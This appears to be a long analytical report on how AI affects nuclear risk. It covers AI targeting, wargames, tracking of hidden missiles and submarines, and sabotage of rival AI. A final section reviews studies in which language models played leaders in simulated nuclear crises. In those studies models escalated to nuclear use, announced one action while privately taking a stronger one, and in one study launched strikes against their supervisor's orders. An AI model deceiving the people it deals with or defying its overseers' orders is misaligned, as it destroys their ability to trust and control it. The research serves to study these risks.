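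It is less certain how much of the speed came from AI. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven in Iran. Most of the detail since then has come from commanders and officials who support the technology. AI's role in the bombing of the school in Minab is also disputed. Klare reports that officials thought human error was the most likely cause, because intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base.

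The target list included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites. A similar list for China or Russia could easily include sites that also carry nuclear orders. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said on March 2 that his inspectors saw no "structured program" to make them, the Arms Control Association reported. The war therefore shows that AI can help commanders hit shared systems quickly, but not how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

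On April 7, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", then agreed to a ceasefire within hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* pointed out that only nuclear weapons could destroy a civilization in a day. When asked on April 23, Trump told reporters that he would not use a nuclear weapon, and asked why he would when the United States had "decimated" Iran conventionally, Reuters (2026) reported. No public evidence connects the threat to AI.

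His answer complicates Acton's argument. If AI makes conventional strikes more effective, the stronger side has less reason to use nuclear weapons, but a losing side with nuclear weapons has more reason to use them. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so only the first effect was possible there. The killing of Iran's supreme leader on the first day may still have made an impression on nuclear-armed rulers elsewhere. Keating suggests that AI could make such strikes easier to carry out, and that one might lead Kim Jong Un or Vladimir Putin to consider using nuclear weapons.

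The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer test, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Keating thinks it was probably the first time two nuclear powers fought each other using AI, both in their weapons and in the false stories they spread. Misinformation flooded social media and pushed both sides toward more aggressive positions, but the fighting stayed conventional. It also lasted only four days, and neither country had anything like the American capacity to find and strike targets.

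### Schneider's crisis games

No war has tested the whole chain, so some of the best evidence about it comes from wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run several large series of games in which people play officials in a crisis.

In one of them, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbor of equal strength stirs up a revolt in a border region. In the second, more severe scenario, it invades and readies its nuclear forces. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbor had the same weapon against them, and the rest were in both situations or neither.

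| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder scenario | Used its cyber weapon, severe scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had it and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was only vulnerable | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, and 9% did in the severe one. The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so the percentages for nuclear use represent only a few teams.

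In the Taiwan example, the victim acts because it fears losing its nuclear forces. The game does not support that step well, since vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The attacker's behavior looks more dangerous. Teams with the cyber weapon trusted it, although the briefing warned them of uncertainties, and often combined it with air or naval strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces. In the severe scenario, just over 30% of the teams without such a weapon included one in their plans anyway.

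Some vulnerable teams also chose to automate nuclear launch or delegate the authority to junior commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if the enemy had attacked only the command system. The players were not heads of state, but their choices count against the view that nobody would give up the decision to launch.

A second series dealt with AI directly. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised an American president during a standoff with Chinese boats near Taiwan. The teams had to set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The organizers randomly varied what they told the teams about its accuracy and its crew's training. In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, killing Chinese militia members. The teams then planned a response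 to a China that was either escalating or trying to keep things as they were.

China's behavior affected what the teams did next, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on the rules the teams set. That is a little worrying, because a less accurate weapon ought to get stricter rules. With only 48 teams, though, the study could have missed a modest difference. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the accident had a 94% chance of doing so again afterward. The figure was 65% for teams that had started with de-escalatory actions.

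After about 300 people had played, Schneider told the Hoover Institution that players generally did not trust the AI and wanted some human oversight even when that oversight made the system less effective. Keating played on the Chinese side in the autumn of 2025. The briefing said the system had reached 95% accuracy in tests, but every group still required a human to give the final order to fire. In Keating's game the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers, as the script required, so the game cannot show how likely such an accident is.

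Neither series tested how having less time to decide affects decisions. The cyber game took about three hours for both scenarios and had no live opponent. Its players had time to argue, and on at least one team they overruled a head of state who wanted to use nuclear weapons. A president with seven minutes to decide might not have time for that argument.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

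Vaddi and Messmer expect faster analysis to leave more time for thought. Blair's timeline for a missile attack supports this. On that timeline, eight or nine minutes pass between detection and the president's briefing. If software halved that, the president would have about eleven minutes to deliberate instead of seven, because the enemy's missiles would arrive no sooner. Radar would also be more likely to confirm or refute the warning before the decision. These benefits depend on the software being reliable and on officers not using the extra minutes to wait for more data before calling the president.

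Singer argues that even a few extra minutes are valuable because leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its early days, and further discussion ruled them out. But that crisis lasted 13 days, and software can't give leaders anywhere near that long when they have seven minutes to decide.

In conventional war, however, the evidence suggests that AI has left less time to decide. The commander of American forces in the Middle East said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Commanders used much of the time they saved to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had very little time to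 review each target. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Commanders had mostly exhausted the target list by July, but the war was still going on in late November.

Warning officers have less reason to behave this way, because they have only one question to answer. But a faster campaign also leaves the other side less time to decide, often deliberately. The same commander praised AI for helping American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That was a military advantage against Iran, but an enemy with nuclear weapons would have to decide in the time left whether strikes on its radars and command posts were the start of a nuclear attack.

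## Whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war by working as its designers intended. If a rival's software could find a country's mobile missiles and submarines, that country might lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or believe it had, and become more willing to launch early. Countries may also fight over AI itself. A government that expected a rival to gain an unbeatable lead in AI might attack the rival's data centers before that happened.

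### The argument about hidden weapons

A country can protect its nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, by hiding them, or by having too many for an attacker to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making weapons harder to hide and protect. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Their International Security policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate.

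Better guidance and navigation explain that change, not AI. But it makes hiding more important, and AI might help with the search. The full argument needs these premises:

- A country deters a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one.
- Silos no longer protect missiles well, so survival depends mostly on weapons that move and hide.
- AI could find those weapons by combining data from many sensors faster than human analysts can.
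- An attacker could destroy the weapons it found before they moved again or fired.
- A government that expects to lose its weapons this way will be readier to use them early.

The main dispute is over whether AI could help a country find and destroy an opponent's hidden nuclear weapons. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible, though governments may react dangerously to the fear of one. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, reached the more worrying conclusion that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilizing.

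### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry many of their land-based missiles on large trucks. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more data on these launchers than its analysts can examine. Machine learning is well suited to picking out a truck from a huge number of images, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures to train software on.

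The attacker then has to hit the launcher. If it is driving at 30 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere within 5 kilometers of its last known position when a warhead arrives ten minutes later, an area of about 79 square kilometers. A three-minute flight would shrink that area to about 7 square kilometers. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn report, an attacker would need three of the 475-kiloton warheads that American submarines carry, or five of the 100-kiloton ones, to be confident of destroying one launcher after a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough if launched from nearby, and even conventional weapons could work from a few minutes away.

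An attacker would therefore need weapons close to the launchers as well as good software. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers. This looks more practical than limiting the software, because satellites can detect a missile battery.

The defender has cheap ways to respond. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. Crews can drive at night or under cloud, hang nets over roads, and build decoys. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites used to track its launchers, which would be far more provocative.

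States could also try to fool the AI used to track their launchers. At one of RAND's 2017 workshops, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track a rival's launchers. Another group, which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing convincing fakes, thought states would be able to prevent this by deceiving the system. Geist has since developed that idea, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence hold.

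The 2026 war with Iran was a partial test. American forces had AI targeting software and could fly drones over the country, yet Singer describes a cat-and-mouse game in AI Frontiers, with Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles before the drones found them. Destroying most of the launchers over several weeks is a success in a conventional war, but in a disarming nuclear strike, each launcher still hidden after the first hour could destroy a city.

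### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, mainly because seawater blocks radar almost completely, and temperature, depth and the seabed distort the low-frequency sound that does travel far. Shipping is also making the oceans noisier while submarines get quieter, and submarines sometimes collide because they fail to detect each other.

AI might still help find submarines by combining faint clues. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a slight wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects large groups of radar satellites to look for wakes, and satellites with lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to. Winter-Levy objects that most such drones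 have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A defender could also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing all four is *p*⁴.

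| Chance of losing each submarine | Chance of losing all four | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

Even an attacker with an independent 90% chance of destroying each of four submarines would face retaliation about one time in three. But only submarines at sea count. Britain has four and keeps at least one on patrol. If only one is at sea, the same attacker would face retaliation one time in ten.

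The result also depends heavily on whether the submarines' chances of being lost are independent. Suppose the attacker has a new way to detect wakes, with a 50% chance of working, that exposes all four submarines if it works and none if it doesn't. Each submarine still has a 50% chance of being lost, but the chance of losing all four is now 50% instead of 6%. In a less extreme case, each submarine has a 90% chance of being lost if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 50%, and the chance of losing all four is about 33%.

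AI could create this kind of shared weakness, because an attacker might use one program to analyze the data on every submarine. A country can reduce the weakness by sending its submarines to different waters or by keeping other weapons on trucks and aircraft. Relying on one program is also a risk for the attacker, since a decoy that fools it once may fool it every time.

Even without AI, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War, according to International Security. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the submarines' noise and partly to geography, since they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The tracking never gave the United States a way to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but it shows that a country's submarines can be exposed for years and that physics alone does not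 guarantee their safety.

Specialists disagree about how long today's submarines will stay hidden. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that recommended putting American missiles on trucks as a backup because of concerns about AI and new sensors.

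It is also unclear which countries would lose most. The United States keeps more of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does, and its submarines rely on hiding in the open ocean. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, points out that Russian and Chinese submarines stay in "bastions", protected waters near home. An enemy would have less ocean to search there, but finding a submarine would be much less useful if the enemy couldn't get past the defending ships and aircraft to sink it.

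### Destroying everything at once

Most nuclear-armed countries don't rely on one kind of weapon. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying all of a country's submarines, a 90% chance of destroying all its mobile missiles and a 90% chance of destroying all its silos, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 73% chance of destroying all three. It would also have to do so within minutes, before the country could launch any of them.

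The attacker might try to disable the command system instead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could make mobile command posts easier to track and cyberattacks more effective. But some bunkers are 700 meters deep in solid rock, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, and orders can travel over several separate networks. The attacker could not test its malware on the real system without risking discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

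Missile defense could in theory stop whatever survived. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Attackers can add decoys much more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors.

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has been too expensive until now but thinks AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leading country could build satellites, drones and interceptors for about a tenth of the current cost. A country without such AI could not keep up. Pimpale illustrates this with a hypothetical interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it shoots down still costs $1 million.

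That illustration requires a hundredfold fall in price, since a tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The evidence for even a tenfold fall is incomplete. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research and development and another 21% or 22% to administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of that, 31% to 51% of their present costs would remain, so costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, since much of the price of specialized parts reflects design and testing. This is plausible, but it also means that the defender, even if it was a year or two behind, could use AI to make cheaper decoys.

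Speed might matter more than cost. New satellites and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can watch. But rivals might not see a sudden improvement in software that analyzes data the attacker already has, so they would not know they needed new countermeasures. 80,000 Hours' guests consider this one of the more dangerous possibilities, because it could briefly leave one country's weapons exposed. They still expect armed forces to need time to test and adopt whatever the software makes possible.

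To order a first strike, a president would have to believe that a system never used in a real attack had found every enemy nuclear weapon. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, describes the optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker can't rule out retaliation. History gives this view some support, since in the late 1940s the United States had the only nuclear weapons and did not use them against the Soviet Union.

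However, some strategists don't think a first strike has to be perfect. Under damage limitation, a policy the United States has long followed, destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is far better than losing 20. This reasoning is strongest when a government already thinks nuclear war is unavoidable. It means AI would have to find only most of the enemy's weapons, rather than all of them.

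### Why fear of exposure is dangerous

A country does not know how well its rival's tracking system works. The rival has strong reasons to keep its abilities secret, and may exaggerate them to gain leverage in a crisis. A cautious government will therefore plan for the possibility that its weapons can be tracked.

In the submarine example, if the defender has a 90% chance of losing each boat, it has a 66% chance of losing its whole fleet. That leaves the attacker with a 34% chance of facing at least one submarine that may carry dozens of warheads. Deterrence might hold because the attacker would be taking a terrible risk, but the defender could hardly feel safe. This helps to explain Geist and Lohn's warning that a nearly effective tracking system might be more dangerous than one that works.

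Fear alone gives a government little reason to start a nuclear war outside a crisis. If its rival also has weapons that could survive a first strike, firing first would turn a possible attack into certain retaliation. The fear matters more once leaders think an attack is coming or has begun, because they will be more inclined to launch on warning if they expect to lose their weapons by waiting. That makes false alarms more dangerous, even if the tracking system that caused the fear never worked.

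A government might also respond by building more warheads, making its mobile launchers faster, or letting junior officers fire without orders from the capital. Some might consider automatic retaliation. All of these would make a disarming strike harder, but most would also make an accident or an unauthorized launch more likely, and a rival would see some of them as preparation for an attack.

Russia may already have reacted this way to American technology in general. At the start of the century, it planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones inherited from the Soviet Union. Geist and Lohn think it changed course partly because it feared for its mobile missiles. It invested in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile. The silo would be unlikely to survive a first strike on its own, so Russia would be under pressure to launch during an attack. Russia also developed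 the Poseidon nuclear drone.

The evidence on China is less clear. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly worried about AI's ability to track mobile launchers. The United States has said that China may be moving toward launch on warning, citing its many new missile silos. But Su and colleagues note that nobody has directly linked AI to these efforts. China could have built the silos because of American missile defenses, or because it wanted a larger arsenal anyway.

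Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to attack enemy weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal. They recognize that this could cause an arms race, but think one is nearly inevitable because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are the same ones armies want for conventional war. A promise not to aim them at nuclear forces would therefore reassure nobody. This is a good reason to doubt that restraint would be enough, but a weaker reason to make the threat explicit, because doing so would strengthen the case for launch on warning in Moscow and Beijing.

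### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

Some people expect a lead in AI to become large enough to decide every other contest. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, consider how governments would respond. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that races alone toward superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and want governments to make it stable, so that the threat of sabotage deters everyone from racing.

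Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three premises, using the example of an American lead over China, and gives personal odds for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

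Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage works as a deterrent, not the chance of war. The same figures give about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Much of the danger of war lies in that scenario, although the two countries might still stop well short of using nuclear weapons.

China might begin the sabotage with cyberattacks on data centers, or pay criminals to cut the centers' cables. More extreme options include killing researchers, firing conventional missiles at data centers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics. American warning officers might mistake the conventional missiles for nuclear ones.

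Delaney collects objections from critics, including researchers at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. The United States could expand its computing power gradually and never cross an obvious line. It might also move its AI into hardened underground sites or spread the work over many places. China may think it can catch up by copying or stealing American models, and so have no need to attack. It would also have to expect American retaliation.

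Defenders of the idea answer some of these objections. They argue that ambiguous threats can deter, as NATO's unclear rules on shooting down Russian aircraft do. A campaign that starts with minor sabotage would let China show how serious it was before anyone fired a missile. Advanced AI also depends on large, concentrated data centers that are hard to protect.

Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody acts, but a country may have to sabotage a rival's AI repeatedly to keep it from advancing, and each attack is another chance to misjudge the response. The plan also requires both countries to leave their AI exposed to attack. Delaney says anyone who favors it should want data centers in remote places and less than the strongest possible cybersecurity. American companies and military officials would find that hard to accept, since weak security would also help thieves.

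The proposal depends on whether hidden nuclear weapons would survive an adversary's superintelligence. If China's would, China could still deter the United States on the issues China cares about most, and would have much less reason to risk war over data centers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to make North Korea do what it wants. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, and that if deterrence would not survive, countries will take great risks to preserve it, whoever is winning.

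Their reasoning makes preventive attack less attractive only to a government that trusts its own deterrent. Pimpale adds that sabotage would help a lagging country only if it acted before its rival's lead became overwhelming. A government unsure of its deterrent would therefore have a reason to act sooner.

The country in the lead might attack too. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, and Craig Wiener want the United States to intervene against rivals' work on superintelligence and perhaps reverse it. They consider this a strategic necessity because they think such AI would be dangerous in an adversary's hands. If China adopted the same reasoning, each country would try to sabotage the other's projects while treating sabotage of its own as an attack.

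### AI arms racing

Governments can fear falling behind in AI even if they don't believe in superintelligence. Singer argues that the more they spend on competing in AI, the less secure they feel. He compares this with the naval race before the First World War. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, or 59% as many, but could still threaten the British fleet. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to its 3,700, or 16% as many. He thinks leaders would not tolerate being that far behind a rival in AI, because they believe one side will win outright, perhaps forever.

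His evidence is mostly government statements. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in it. Such language helps win budgets, so it may overstate what leaders privately believe, but rivals have to plan around it either way.

Uncertainty makes the fear worse, because intelligence agencies can count ships and missiles but can't easily measure how good a rival's AI is or predict what it would do in battle. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. He thinks those mistakes contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. A supposed AI gap would be harder to disprove, because spy planes could photograph only data centers.

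This kind of racing would raise the risk of nuclear war indirectly, by making leaders more likely to believe that a rival could find their submarines or was about to gain a permanent lead, and less willing to accept limits on their own programs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want officials to be careful when they talk about the need to race or to be first to build a decisive weapon. That would require almost no resources, although officials who have justified large budgets by warning of a race may be reluctant to stop.

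## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

American commanders have used a language model to help rank targets in a conventional war, and Matlin et al. (2025) report that military organizations have begun to use such models in war games. Asking one for advice in a nuclear crisis would be a small further step. Nobody has observed this in a real crisis, so researchers have models play leaders or advisers in simulated ones. The results range from near-total restraint to near-certain launch, sometimes for the same model, so the design of each experiment matters as much as its main result.

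### The first experiments

A 2021 study, cited in a policy brief by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gave some cause for concern before anyone tested language models in simulated crises. In the study, war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, into simulated conflicts. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons.

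In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the same Taiwan crisis game as their human experts. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Xu and colleagues (2025) then tested 12 later models and got results similar to Rivera's. Some launched nuclear strikes even though this violated their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning ability did not prevent this.

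### Payne's tournament

The most detailed games so far are in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 warheads and better technology, while the other has 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

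In each turn, a model goes through these steps:

1. It assesses the situation, the rival's credibility and its own judgment.
2. It predicts the rival's next action and gives its confidence.
3. It announces what it intends to do, which Payne calls the signal.
4. It privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal.

Both sides move at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice until the next turn.

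The actions form a ladder of 30 steps. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 11 are diplomatic, economic or conventional military actions, and ten are nuclear. Payne gives each step a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models receive only verbal descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" has a value of 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, a threat against major cities 850, and an attack on the capital and population centers 1,000.

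| Highest level reached, as a share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne counts 14 games for each model, so 7% is one game. The row for tactical use also includes threats with values of 850 and 950, which a model could make without firing a weapon. By the same counting rule, at least one side reached the tactical-use level in 95% of the games.

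The models treated full-scale war as a much more serious step than a battlefield strike. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne writes that they still showed little horror at full-scale war, even after reminders of how devastating it would be. Threats seldom worked, and the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, though a model that was losing might fight less intensely for a while. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up 45 of roughly 650 choices.

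The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at the lowest levels of escalation, which built trust, but at the middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases.

### The deadline effect

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached the tactical level in 17% of all its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight against other models and reached the tactical level in every game. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games against other models, compared with all six without one.

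In one of the deadline scenarios, two sides compete for mineral deposits, and whoever holds more territory after turn 15 gets everything. GPT-5.2 was losing to Claude on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that it would certainly be defeated if it didn't use nuclear weapons. It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat was enough to overcome this. He says he can't confirm it without access to OpenAI's training details. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. In two of the deadline scenarios, the model's state or government faced destruction, which could make any player more aggressive. The mineral scenario is better evidence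 for a deadline effect, since its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons or national survival, but its winner-takes-all rule may have mattered as much as the time limit.

### Whether the game pushed the models toward war

Some of the prompts come close to recommending nuclear war. In the first-strike scenario, a player reads that its rival is about to attack, that whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", and that success requires decisive nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war only once, on turn 4 of this scenario. The regime-survival prompt ends with the statement that "all options must be considered". All seven scenarios describe severe consequences for backing down.

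The scoring is probably a bigger problem. The side that chooses the higher step on the ladder gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two choices is wider. A side wins outright once its lead reaches a fixed size. Threats against cities count for much less until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which gives both players a reason to use one. The game ends as soon as one side wins, so a model can attack the other's cities on the final turn without suffering retaliation. The rules treat the result as mutual destruction only if both sides choose full-scale war in the same turn.

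The models did not see the numbers, but they saw the result of every earlier turn and could infer which actions worked. This makes it less surprising that they left the concessions unused. A side that made a concession would normally lose ground, and no settlement could leave both sides better off. GPT-5.2's losses in the open-ended games are also weak evidence about whether restraint fails in real crises, because the game's design made restraint a losing strategy.

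Accidents also added to the escalation. Every nuclear-level action had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side responsible was told that this was unintended. The probability rose with the assessed risk of miscalculation. The models assessed that risk in their forecasts, so a model that forecast a higher risk seems to have been more likely to have an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

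The accident rule caused two of the three full-scale wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and, in the other, several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The rule turned both choices into attacks on cities. Without it, there would have been one full-scale war in 21 games, in the scenario that told players to strike first.

Payne included accidents to see how the models would handle them, which is reasonable, because real crises have produced unauthorized and mistaken actions. But accidents in his simulation can only escalate the conflict, while real ones can also prevent escalation, for example when a missile fails to launch or an order does not arrive.

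The descriptions of the leaders may also have influenced the models. One leader is described as "unpredictable" and highly tolerant of risk, and Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool echo that description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its characteristic behavior in both roles.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Even in the first-strike scenario, Claude opened one game by returning its forces to their starting positions because it judged the intelligence unreliable. The differences between models are more believable than the overall rate of nuclear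 use, though Payne's 21 games are too few to measure either precisely.

### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with many short questions instead of a few long games. The team came from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Two international relations specialists on the team wrote the 151 scenarios from published research. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each are about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

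The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries into each scenario and adding sentences that changed the framing. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state by picking one of five randomly ordered options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one scenario, China's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini advised the United States to threaten nuclear use, on the grounds that this would set a clear red line without starting a nuclear war.

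Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of escalation answers, and almost all of these were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts overall, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, were also the least consistent.

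The share of nuclear options depended more on which country the models advised than on how the prompt framed the crisis. It averaged 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' doctrines rather than bias, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use. Some prompts added that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

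A model's behavior in one area was a poor guide to its behavior in another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but rejected arms control more often than most. Nearly every answer advised against building nuclear weapons.

These figures also depend on the multiple-choice format. Two of the five escalation options are nuclear, so a model answering at random would choose a nuclear option 40% of the time, well above the actual rates. Real advisers can also suggest calling the adversary, consulting allies or waiting for better information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The team has no answers from human experts for comparison, so it can't say whether 8% or 23% is high.

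### Why the two results differ

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | A leader trying to win | An adviser recommending one action |
| Decisions | A series of turns against another model | One answer with no consequences |
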